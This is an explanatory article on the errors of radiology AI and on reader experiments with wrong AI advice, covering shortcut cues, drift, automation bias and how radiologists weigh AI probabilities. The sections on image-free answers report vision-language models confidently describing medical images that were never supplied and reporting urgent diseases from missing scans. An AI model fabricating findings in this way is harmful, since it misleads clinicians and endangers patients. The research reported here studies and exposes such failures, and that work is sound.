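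The problem persists in newer models. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested models that learn by matching images with text. All but one classified pneumothorax better on X-rays with a drain than on those without one, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a score that combines sensitivity with predictive value.

A chest drain is easy to see, so a radiologist who knows about this shortcut can discount a pneumothorax alarm when a drain is present and, more usefully, put less trust in the absence of an alarm when there is no drain. Radiologists can't adjust for some other cues in this way because they can't see them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites earlier work by the same group on brain MRI, in which classifiers for Alzheimer's disease used signs of the patient's sex and race that people could not make out in the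 scan.

### Weak groups behind a good average

An average can hide a poor result in a small group. If a tool is right in 52% of cases from a group that makes up 5% of patients, and in 92% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 90%.

Women who have had breast surgery, or who carry the metal clips that mark a biopsy site, are a plausible group of this kind, because scars and clips change the mammogram. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* identified 18 such women who developed cancer within a year of a negative screening. The software had given 10 of the 18 examinations an intermediate or elevated risk score. In only 3 of those 10 had it marked the cancer. In the other 7 it had marked another part of the breast, much as Transpara rated the German mammogram 9 out of 10 for benign specks. MRI found half of the 18 cancers, so some may have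 been invisible on a mammogram, and 3 in 18 is therefore not the tool's sensitivity.

Subgroup comparisons are easy to misread. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight freely downloadable systems on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. The largest gap in accuracy between women and men, 5.9 percentage points, occurred in a model that received only the text of the question. Because this model received no image, the gap must come from a different mix of questions for women and men or from chance.

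The researchers also blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as abnormal. The model Gemma-4-26B then changed 72.1% of its correct answers on X-rays taken with the beam entering from behind, the usual view for patients who can stand, but only 21.0% on front-to-back X-rays, which are common for patients in bed. The model seems to have relied less on the visible abnormality in the sicker patients, although the comparison does not adjust for the different diseases in the two sets.

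If somebody has measured and published the AI's poor performance on a group of patients, the radiologist can recognise a patient in that group from a clip or the view label on the image. Auditors usually compare groups defined in hospital records, such as by age or sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this misses failures due to properties of the image signal that nobody records. Neither the auditor nor the radiologist would know that the AI performs poorly on images with those properties.

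### A new hospital, or the same one later

*From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* argues that accuracy depends on both the software and the hospital using it. The scanner, software settings, slice thickness, timing of contrast injections, technologists' habits and patients all affect the image. The article compares this with antibiotic resistance, which doctors look up for their own hospital because another hospital's figures may not apply.

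*Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) tested two models, CheXagent and MedGemma, on three collections of X-rays. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, CheXagent's false positive rate was 56 percentage points higher in one collection than in another. In the third, PadChest, MedGemma reported no finding as present in 21,862 judgements, and CheXagent missed every positive case for five of six findings. The failures on PadChest may be due more to how the image files reached the models than to the patients, but a hospital with the same problem would get equally useless output.

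Retraining on better material does not remove the problem. Sharma and colleagues trained one version of a model on the spoken reasoning in *CheXthought*, and it was right on 76.0% of the normal X-rays from one public collection but 35.3% of those from another.

Performance can also drift at a single hospital, and a radiologist cannot detect a gradual decline from the image being read. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* attributes this drift to changes in the patient population, the imaging equipment, the diagnostic criteria and the standards of reporting. It is hard to say how fast installed products drift. The Mayo Clinic has released 17 of its own algorithms into practice since 2019, and Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, found few reports of practical experience with monitoring.

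### What the software never received

Software that receives only today's image cannot take into account that the patient had a lung operation in March, or that a nodule has stayed the same size for six years. Errors caused by this missing history are the easiest to spot, because the AI's finding conflicts with the older scans or the referral.

The value of the clinical history is less clear than radiologists might expect. In *CheXthought*, readings that mentioned the clinical context matched the original report more often than those that did not (29.4% against 24.9%), with a much larger difference for pneumothorax. But the two groups of readings covered different images. When Sharma and colleagues compared readers of the same image, the advantage shrank to 1.4 percentage points, and readings that mentioned the context matched worse almost as often as they matched better. If anything, the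 comparison should favour readings that mention the history, because whoever wrote the original report probably had it too.

Giving the software more information also creates new ways to fail. Gurram and colleagues cite a study in which a misleading case description sharply lowered one model's accuracy. Earlier scans help only if the model can use them. Sharma and colleagues gave MedGemma 1.5 series of X-rays from the same patients and asked how the disease had developed. It was right for 59% of the series in the correct order but only 24% in reverse order, possibly because it relied partly on how disease typically develops. A model they trained on radiologists' reasoning and on where the radiologists had looked scored 95% and 87%, so this weakness looks fixable.

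### Right answers without the image

Vision-language models can go wrong in all these ways, and they can also describe an image that nobody has given them. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images without supplying them. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from missing medical images, it reported diseases more often than normal results, and some of the diseases were urgent, such as heart attack. If an image fails to upload, a model could therefore produce an alarming report with no error message.

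The models also kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy across six standard benchmarks with the images removed. Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only model on the questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test questions, it beat every leading image-reading model, and the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

This seriously undermines the benchmarks, whose questions evidently give away many of the answers. It is weaker evidence against the models, because a model that can guess without the image might still use the image when it has one. Lotfinia and colleagues tested this by keeping the question and swapping the X-ray for another patient's. When the new X-ray made the opposite answer correct, the four systems that used the image at all still repeated about half of the answers they had originally got right. One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered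 yes to every question. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

Gurram and colleagues used image-editing software to erase only the lesion and fill in plausible tissue, a much finer change than swapping the whole image. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion alone. They tested nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, on X-rays, CT, MRI, breast ultrasound and colonoscopy images. The models answered correctly on 83% to 89% of images that contained a lesion. After the lesion was erased, they still reported the finding on 41% to 62%. The researchers tried cautionary warnings and higher reasoning settings on three of the models, but these did not solve the problem.

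Some of those reports may have been correct, because it is difficult to erase a lesion completely. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist reviewed 36 of the erased images and judged only 20 to be free of the finding. On those 20, the nine models still reported it 43% of the time. The sample is small, but incomplete erasure does not explain these errors.

Unlike earlier models, none of the nine newer models reported a finding when shown a plain grey image. All nine asked for a better image, which may be partly because the test offered that reply as an option. But when Sharma and colleagues ran a similar test, asking several small open models to interpret a chest X-ray without attaching one, the models produced findings every time.

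A radiologist has little chance of recognising this error mode in a single case. A correct answer looks like competent reading, and the explanation doesn't help expose a wrong one, because models' accounts of missing images looked just like their accounts of real ones. Gurram and colleagues trained MedScope-4B to respond to erasures, and it then reported only 10% of the erased lesions. On unedited pairs of colonoscopy images, however, it was no better than the model they had started from.

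### Invented findings and wrong locations

A false statement in a draft report is easier to check, since the radiologist can compare it with the image. *RadMatch* (2026) counted clinically significant errors, including both missed and invented findings, in drafts by many models. The best chest X-ray models made 0.37 such errors per report in a collection of mostly normal examinations and 2.08 in one from emergency and hospital patients. For CT of the abdomen, no model beat a fixed template in which everything was reported as normal. Such a template misses every abnormality but contains no invented ones, so a model can beat it only by stating more correct findings than unsupported ones.

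In *CheXthought*, Sharma and colleagues compared the reasoning of three models with that of radiologists and trainees. They took 300 chest X-rays, half of them normal, for which they already had a radiologist's or trainee's spoken reasoning, and asked the models to reason through them in the same format. Three other radiologists then scored all the texts from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had produced them.

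| Average score | Human readers | GPT 5.2 | MedGemma 1.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness of findings | 4.67 | 4.25 | 4.17 | 4.03 |
| Support for conclusions | 4.84 | 4.37 | 3.99 | 4.26 |
| Factual accuracy | 4.88 | 4.19 | 4.12 | 3.83 |
| Location | 4.88 | 3.79 | 4.34 | 3.50 |
| Overall | 4.81 | 4.14 | 4.13 | 3.89 |

The human readers did better than the models on every measure, though the models came close in the quality of their arguments. The models fell further short on facts, and the two general-purpose models did worst on location, for example by placing a shadow in the right lung when it was in the left. Their location scores were lower on abnormal X-rays, where location matters, than on normal ones. GPT 5.2 dropped from 4.20 on normal X-rays to 3.42 on abnormal ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.07 to 2.96. MedGemma, a smaller model built for medicine, scored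 higher on abnormal X-rays (4.62) than on normal ones (4.03).

All three models are now old, and a newer one might do better. Radiologists correcting drafts should still check the side and position of each finding, even when the reasoning reads well. Directing the model may also reduce location errors, since *CheXthought* found that giving a model a radiologist's search path as a hint recovered many missed findings.

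### What one image can reveal

The table sorts the error modes by where a sign might appear. A radiologist can look for the signs in the middle column in the case at hand, but finding those in the right-hand column requires records of many cases or a deliberate test.

| Error mode | Sign in the single case | Where it shows across cases |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm in a low-risk population | None in the image, but the setting is known | Share of alarms that prove true |
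| Missed faint or rare finding | Only the finding itself | Later diagnoses in cleared patients |
| Reliance on a drain or lettering | The drain or lettering is visible | Accuracy with and without it |
| Reliance on an invisible cue | None | Accuracy by sex, age and race |
| Weak subgroup | Visible if someone has identified the group | Accuracy within the group |
| New site or drift | Usually none | Alarm rates and repeated audits |
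| Missing history or earlier scans | Conflict with the patient's record | Comparison with and without them |
| Invented finding or wrong side | Text does not match the image | Error counts in drafts |
| Answer that ignores the image | None | Swapped or altered images |

Poor image quality is one of the visible signs that an AI's answer may be unreliable. When Sharma and colleagues blurred chest X-rays, MedGemma 1.5 flagged the poor quality in only 20% of cases. A radiologist would notice the blur at once and could treat the answer with caution.

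Monitoring is much better at detecting extra false alarms than extra misses. If the specificity of the screening tool in the first table falls from 90% to 80%, the number of alarms per 1,000 people rises from 108 to 207, and staff across the department complain. If sensitivity falls by the same amount, the tool misses two ill people per 1,000 instead of one. No radiologist could notice that from daily work, and the number of alarms would barely change.

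To count misses, a hospital has to find out who was really ill. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current monitoring as largely manual and reactive, relying on informal complaints, occasional audits and reports of harm. The problem is worst where software clears X-rays that no radiologist reads. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists re-read a random sample of them. At the rates in the screening example, they would have to re-read about 900 cleared X-rays to expect to find one miss. A sample of 20,000 would contain about 22 misses at 90% sensitivity and 45 at 80%. That difference is large enough to tell the two apart, provided the radiologists who re-read the X-rays don't miss the same cases.

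## Reader experiments with wrong AI answers

A radiologist who disagrees with the software usually has to wait for a biopsy or a later scan to find out which was right. Experiments avoid this wait by using past cases with known diagnoses. If researchers also know what the software will display, they can choose cases it gets wrong and count how often radiologists override it.

Researchers have to deliberately select cases that the AI got wrong, because a random sample contains too few. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a study of bleeding in the brain, AI software missed 4.09% of the bleeds. At that rate, a random sample with 30 bleeds would contain about one miss. Other experiments avoid AI errors. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* gave emergency physicians only correct output, so it could show how they respond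 to good advice but could not detect automation bias.

Some researchers collect real errors from a commercial product, and others invent the AI's answers. Real errors occur on images that were hard for the software and may also be hard for people. Researchers can assign an invented error to any image, including one that most radiologists would read correctly, but it may not resemble the errors that real software makes.

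### Twelve wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. It suggested a BI-RADS category for each mammogram, but the researchers had invented the suggestions. BI-RADS is the standard scale that radiologists use to classify breast findings and decide what should happen next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

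| Readers | Average experience | Right category when the AI was right | Right category when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, the very experienced readers chose the right category for five or six of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, and the inexperienced readers for two or three. Dratsch had expected the less experienced readers to be misled, but said in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that he was surprised highly experienced radiologists were affected too. Experience helped most when the suggested category was too high. In those cases, the researchers' bias score was 4.0 for the inexperienced group, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

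The fall from 82.3% to 45.5% probably overstates the harm done by wrong advice. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the radiologists' unaided accuracy on the same 12 is unknown. Part of the gap may reflect help from the correct suggestions. A wrong category is also often a milder error than a missed cancer. If a radiologist wrongly moves a finding from "benign" to "probably benign", the patient usually just has an extra follow-up scan.

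The radiologists also chose a wrong category for about a fifth of the mammograms with a correct suggestion. The purported AI was right on 70% of the last 40 mammograms. At the rates in the table, the very experienced readers would have scored 71% on that mix, the moderately experienced 64% and the inexperienced 62%. Only the very experienced readers would have matched the software, although the researchers had chosen its accuracy.

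### Real errors from a commercial product

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used real AI errors and compared readings made with and without AI. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, first read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with marks from a Lunit product, which outlined every region that scored at least 10 out of 100. The researchers chose the set so that the software was wrong on 28 of the 60, missing 14 cancers and raising false alarms on 14 healthy women.

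Without AI, the median reader found 71% of the cancers that the software missed, or 10 of the 14. Seeing the software's output cut this by nearly half, to 39%, or between five and six cancers. The calculation behind co-piloting relies on the radiologist as a back-up who can catch the cancers that the software misses.

The readers did better with AI on the mammograms where it raised a false alarm. The median reader correctly cleared 21% of these healthy women without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such mammogram, on which the software placed three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked it for recall without AI, and two did so with AI. The low scores may have reassured readers whose own suspicion had been higher.

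The readers may also have applied a stricter standard for recalling women in the second round, regardless of what the software marked. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, as in these results. Because the unaided round always came first, it is hard to separate the effect of the AI from a general change between rounds.

### Why a missing mark is hard to override

A radiologist who doubts a mark can check that area and reject the suspected finding. If the software marks nothing, the radiologist can disagree only by searching the whole image and reporting a finding that the software did not mark.

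Radiologists also see the software's false marks every day but learn of its misses late, if at all. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports comments from radiologists who had used a commercial tool to look for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. Many trusted that the maker had tuned the tool for high sensitivity and worried little about what it might miss.

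That attitude can be reasonable. An early mammography program, R2 ImageChecker, correctly marked about 90% of cancers in one evaluation, but in one test set it also placed marks on the mammograms of 73% of healthy women. On those figures, a mark raised the odds of cancer only 1.2-fold, while the absence of marks cut the odds to a little over a third of what they had been. A reader who learned to ignore the marks and relax when there were none would have been responding sensibly to how the program usually behaved.

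Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, tested how readers decide when the program is wrong. Strigini, from the same group, had modelled the reader and the aid as one system, and the model required an estimate of how often readers fail when the aid fails. The researchers assembled 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the program had missed. Twenty readers who knew the program from an earlier trial read the cases with its marks, and 19 other readers read them without. The researchers then set aside six cancers that were probably invisible on the mammograms.

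When the program placed no marks on a mammogram showing cancer, readers who saw its output made the right decision 33% of the time, compared with 54% for unaided readers. When it marked only the wrong places, the figures were 55% and 67%. The absence of marks therefore impaired readers' decisions more than misplaced marks did. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random because they planned the unaided group only after seeing the first results.

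Some readers did not notice how much worse the program had become. In the earlier trial it had missed roughly a third of the cancers, and now it missed two-thirds. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the share of missed cancers was unchanged, and five found the marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed cancers. Readers may have paid less attention to an unmarked mammogram and stopped searching too soon. Or they may have seen the suspicious spot, been unsure about it, and dismissed it because the program hadn't marked it. The program's maker had designed it only to help readers notice things, so in the second case readers were using it for a judgement it could not make. Asking readers to search for longer would help only those who had not yet found the spot.

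When asked directly, radiologists don't seem to believe that a negative result rules out cancer. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022) gave 28 radiologists the cancer rate in a group of women, a detection system's sensitivity and false alarm rate, and its yes-or-no result for one mammogram that they could not see. The radiologists tended to overestimate the chance of cancer after both positive and negative results, even when the system's stated sensitivity was 100%, which made cancer impossible after a negative result. Since they trusted negative results too little when asked for an estimate, the misses in reading experiments may have more to do with how people search images and settle doubts than with any explicit estimate of the software's reliability.

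### What eye tracking can show

Eye tracking could help separate the two explanations. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes early work by Kundel and Nodine, who recorded where radiologists looked when they missed a nodule on a chest X-ray. In about 30% of the errors, the radiologist never looked at the nodule. In another 25%, they looked at it for less than 600 milliseconds, which Kundel and Nodine took as a failure to recognise it. In the remaining 45%, they looked for longer but still made the wrong decision.

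Taib and colleagues measured much less specific changes. On the cancers that the software missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eyes on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without, or 11 instead of about 12 over a 25-second reading. On the false alarms, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie reports this second result for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract gives it for the false alarms.

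In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), the researchers interpret the lower fixation rate as reduced search effort that left cancers undetected. The breast radiologist Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, goes further, writing that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism". That is too strong, because the number of pauses per second does not show whether a reader looked at the cancer. A reader who stopped searching early and one who looked at the cancer and dismissed it could have the same rate. It is also hard to see how one fewer pause per reading could by itself nearly halve readers' detections, though a small average change may hide large changes in a few readings.

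Looking at less of the image isn't necessarily harmful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. But in an older experiment, described by Ridley (2012) in *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, people searched images less completely when software marked some of the targets, and they lost roughly as much on unmarked targets as they gained on marked ones.

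Marks can also make people look at more of an image. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, showed three radiologists 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes around suspected nodules. When the box was in the right place, the radiologists' eyes reached the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner, but they then read for longer and covered more of the lungs. But the session with boxes came first, so the radiologists may have read faster without them because they had got used to the task.

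### When false alarms mislead

In several other experiments, false alarms misled readers. Kim and colleagues gave nine radiologists 20 scans of the brain's arteries, half of which had at least one false mark from a commercial AI tool. They showed the readers five correct examples beforehand and told them to look at the marks first. The three trainees rated the falsely marked spots "certainly not" an aneurysm in 63% of readings without AI and 23% with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI in 21 of 30 readings with AI, compared with 9 of 30 without it. The three most experienced readers gave the "certainly not" rating in 63% of readings, with or without the marks.

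The same tool raised the trainees' sensitivity from 69% to 100%, so trusting it helped them as well as hurting them. The balance between benefit and harm in practice depends on how rare the disease is. Kim and colleagues calculate that if 2% of patients have an aneurysm, only about one in nine positive results from a typical program is correct.

A chest X-ray experiment in Rhode Island produced large effects in both directions. Six radiologists decided whether each of 90 patients, half of whom had lung cancer, needed a follow-up CT scan. They first read the X-rays without AI, then read them again in three later sessions, months apart, with results they thought came from different AI programs. The researchers had invented these results and made 12 of them wrong in every session (4 missed cancers and 8 false alarms). They dropped one radiologist from the analysis for guessing that the experiment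 was about the readers' behaviour.

Depending on the session, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's result would be kept in the patient's file or deleted. In one session, the program also drew a box around the region it flagged as suspicious.

| Session | Cancers missed when the AI missed them | Needless CT scans when the AI raised a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
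| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong answers clearly did damage in every row with AI, but the differences between those rows are much less certain. Five radiologists reading eight false alarms make 40 readings per session, so the fall from 86.0% to 80.5% when the result was deleted amounts to about two readings. That fall was statistically significant, but the matching fall in missed cancers was not. The researchers suspect that radiologists are less willing to contradict an AI if the file will record the disagreement. This effect could well be smaller in an experiment without patients or lawyers than in a hospital.

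The program drew boxes only on X-rays that it called abnormal, so none of the four cancers it missed had one. Oddly, radiologists still missed fewer of these cancers in the session with boxes. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved effort on the marked X-rays and left more attention for the unmarked ones. But that session always came last, so practice could also explain the result.

The average can also hide large differences between readers. Matsumoto and colleagues included 12 X-rays on which the purported AI left a nodule unmarked. One radiologist found 8 of these nodules in the session without boxes but only 2 in the session with boxes. The other two radiologists did slightly better in the session with boxes. On 12 healthy X-rays with a false box, the first radiologist was correct on 7 without the boxes and 2 with them, while the others lost only one or two. The first radiologist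 went along with the purported AI on 95% of all cases.

The next table gives the share of correct readings on cases that the AI got wrong, first without AI and then with it.

| Experiment | Readers | Source of the AI's errors | AI missed the disease | AI raised a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taib and colleagues | 10 | Real product | 71% → 39% | 21% → 39% |
| Alberdi and colleagues, unmarked cancers | 20 with, 19 without | Real product | 54% → 33% | – |
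| Rhode Island chest X-rays | 5 | Invented | 97% → 67–79% | 49% → 14–20% |
| Matsumoto and colleagues | 3 | Invented | 56% → 47% | 86% → 64% |
| Kim and colleagues, spots rated "certainly not" an aneurysm | 9 | Real product | – | 62% → 44% |

Performance fell in every experiment that included AI misses. False alarms also reduced performance in three of the four experiments that tested them, while Taib and colleagues found an improvement in the fourth. That one result is not enough to conclude that false marks are safe because radiologists will dismiss them.

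Some of the difference may come from how the AI presented its answer. In Rhode Island the program labelled an X-ray "Abnormal", and an experimenter read the label aloud. The British readers saw outlines with scores, many of them presumably low, and could treat them as places to check. They also had little room to get worse, because without AI they had already recalled about four-fifths of the healthy women in this group. The mammograms that the software wrongly flagged evidently looked suspicious to people too.

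Taib and colleagues recommend that makers set thresholds to miss as few cancers as possible without increasing the number of marks. For a given program, these aims conflict, because a lower threshold produces more marks. More marks also lengthened readings in their experiment, from a median of 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

### A wrong diagnosis with a good argument

Language models pose a different problem because they give reasons for the diagnoses they suggest. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports an experiment from Seoul National University Hospital, published in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays, CT, MRI or PET scans. According to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, they first chose diagnoses from a list on their own, then received suggestions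 and reasons from one of two models assigned at random.

The researchers deliberately made one source of advice much worse than the other. GPT-5, working from clinical information and radiologists' written descriptions of the images, was right in 76% of cases. The older GPT-4o, working from clinical information and the images themselves, was right in 27%. Because both the models and their inputs differed, the gap doesn't measure how much the radiologists' descriptions helped.

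Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept a wrong suggestion, with an odds ratio of 0.54. At that ratio, if less expert readers accepted 60% of wrong suggestions, more expert readers would accept about 45%. Expertise meant familiarity with the type of scan, so a radiologist who resists bad advice on a CT scan might be easier to mislead on an MRI. Readers who were more confident in their own diagnosis also accepted fewer wrong suggestions, though this effect was weaker.

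Better explanations made readers less likely to reject a correct diagnosis but more likely to accept an incorrect one (odds ratio 1.71). If acceptance of incorrect diagnoses started at the same 60%, it would rise to about 72%.

One patient's chest-wall lump was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining of the lung. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer, and in support described a well-defined nodule that took up contrast strongly. The researchers rated the explanation 4 out of 5, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. An explanation like this is hard to check against the scan. If the description is accurate but the diagnosis is wrong, the reader needs to know which other diseases look the same to catch the error.

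A good explanation can also correct readers' mistakes, so distrusting every fluent explanation would mean losing some useful help. In another case, three of five readers had chosen a wrong diagnosis for a man with diabetes and a lung infection. The model correctly suggested mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal disease, and pointed to a ring-shaped shadow and fast-growing cavities. All five readers then gave the right answer.

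### How far the results carry over to practice

These experiments have between 3 and 39 readers, and some of the effects were measured on only a handful of images. The readers also knew that no patient would be harmed, and it is unclear which way this biases the results. Some may have taken less care than usual, but Kim and colleagues think their readers were probably more thorough than in a busy clinic, because they had explicit instructions to look for aneurysms.

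Disease was far more common in these experiments than in most clinics. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that a worklist with many cancers may change a radiologist's threshold for recall without the radiologist noticing. In Alberdi and colleagues' experiment, both groups read the same cases, so the high share of cancers can't explain why one group did worse. But it could make the difference larger or smaller than in real screening, where a reader may read more than a hundred mammograms without encountering a cancer.

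Familiarity with the software could also make readers either better or worse at catching its errors. Taib and colleagues' readers had little previous experience with AI, and with more they might learn to search unmarked mammograms more carefully. But in an editorial quoted by Hall, the breast radiologist Paola Clauser worries that radiologists used to a program that performs well might overlook a change after a software update. Alberdi and colleagues' readers similarly overlooked the extra misses.

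The most important difference from practice is how often the AI was wrong. The purported AI in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment erred on 30% of the mammograms after the first ten, and the real product erred on 47% of Taib and colleagues' set. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying Dratsch and colleagues' figures directly to practice because of the high error rate and because the AI was simulated. A radiologist using software that errs less often may trust it more and be worse at catching each error, but will have fewer errors to catch.

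In Taib and colleagues' experiment, seeing the AI's output lowered radiologists' sensitivity from 71% to 39% on cancers that the AI had missed. If an AI with the same effect missed 10% of cancers, then out of every 100 cancers, radiologists would miss about 3 that they would have found alone. If it missed only 4%, they would miss about 1. To find more cancers overall, the AI's marks on the cancers it does detect would have to help radiologists find more extra cancers than they lost.

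## Experiments on weighing AI predictions, and the case for dividing the work

To find out whether an AI's help outweighs the harm from its errors, researchers have to compare radiologists' readings with and without its ordinary output, including its mistakes. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) did this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, with 227 professional radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 past patients at Stanford. They first circulated their results in 2023, and the latest version dates from August 2026. They estimated how much weight the radiologists gave the AI's predictions and how much they should have given them, and concluded that in most cases either the radiologist or the AI should decide alone.

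### An AI that was more accurate but did not help

The radiologists always saw the X-ray. The researchers randomly varied whether they also saw the AI's predictions, the clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), both or neither. The predictions were a list of probabilities, one for each abnormality. The AI did not mark the image, so a radiologist could not tell which part of it had led to a given probability. For each abnormality, the radiologist gave a probability on a slider and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

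The AI was CheXpert, a model that Stanford researchers published in 2019 after training it on 224,316 chest X-rays. The model is too old for the results to be much evidence of how accurate today's products are. They are more useful as evidence of how radiologists respond to an AI's probability estimates.

Most chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so five experienced chest radiologists from Mount Sinai read every case with its clinical history. A finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates exceeded 50%. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with this panel.

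Of the 227 radiologists, 159 read images from 60 patients once each, 15 in each of the four conditions. Another 33, from a Vietnamese hospital group, read images from the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The last 35 read images from 50 patients without AI and then again with it. The repeated readings are the most informative because they show how much the AI changes one person's opinion of the same image.

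The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung, which may be fluid, pus or blood) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (a problem with the heart or the centre of the chest). On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' unaided probabilities scored 0.88, so the radiologists' probabilities added information that the AI's predictions lacked.

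The radiologists did use the predictions, and seeing them narrowed the gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by about 18%. But the predictions brought the radiologists no closer to the experts' verdict. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average distance from that verdict was 0.226 with the X-ray alone. Adding the AI increased it by 0.003, a difference well within chance, while adding the clinical history reduced it by 4%. The AI also made the readings about 4% slower.

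The average effect combines help in some cases with harm in others. Seeing the AI's prediction improved radiologists' assessments when the predicted probability of a finding was below 20%, but made them worse when it was in the middle of the range. The predictions also improved the assessments of radiologists who had been unsure and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that the finding was absent. Very few predictions were above 80%, so the experiment can't establish what happens when the AI is confident that a finding is present.

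This depends partly on the choice of standard. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the Mount Sinai panel with the average opinion of the other participants, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists, and seeing its predictions made readings slightly worse on average. That test is somewhat unfair to the AI, because a radiologist who moves towards its prediction moves away from colleagues who read without it. When the standard was the Mount Sinai panel's average probability without a cut-off, the AI helped slightly. The average effect is therefore close to zero, but it is uncertain whether it is positive or negative.

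Lack of effort or information is an unlikely explanation. The researchers offered some participants a $120 bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference. Before starting, all participants read about the AI's accuracy, saw 50 example X-rays with its predictions and had to pass a comprehension test. Only 16% said afterwards that they thought the AI was inaccurate.

A smaller German experiment was more favourable to AI assistance. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues asked six trainee radiologists and two medical students to report 35 bedside chest X-rays on a form. When an AI had already filled in the form, the readers' agreement with an expert panel rose from 0.60 to 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their average time per X-ray fell from 37 to 25 seconds. Novices improved most. But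 the AI alone scored 0.81, so on balance the readers made its answers worse by changing them. These readers had more to gain from the AI than Agarwal and colleagues' participants, because they were junior and the AI had trained on X-rays from their own hospital.

### The weights b and d

To explain how accurate predictions could fail to help, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines evidence by the rules of probability. The calculation uses odds, so a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4. New evidence multiplies the odds. If an AI score is three times as common among patients with a finding as among patients without it, the odds should triple. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and each piece of evidence can then have a weight:

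log odds after seeing the AI = b × log(evidence ratio of the AI's score) + d × log odds before seeing it

The ideal reader has b = 1 and d = 1. A reader shows automation bias if b is greater than d, and automation neglect if b is less than d. In the best-fitting version of the model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. At that value of b, an AI score that should have multiplied the odds by 10 multiplied them by only 1.8.

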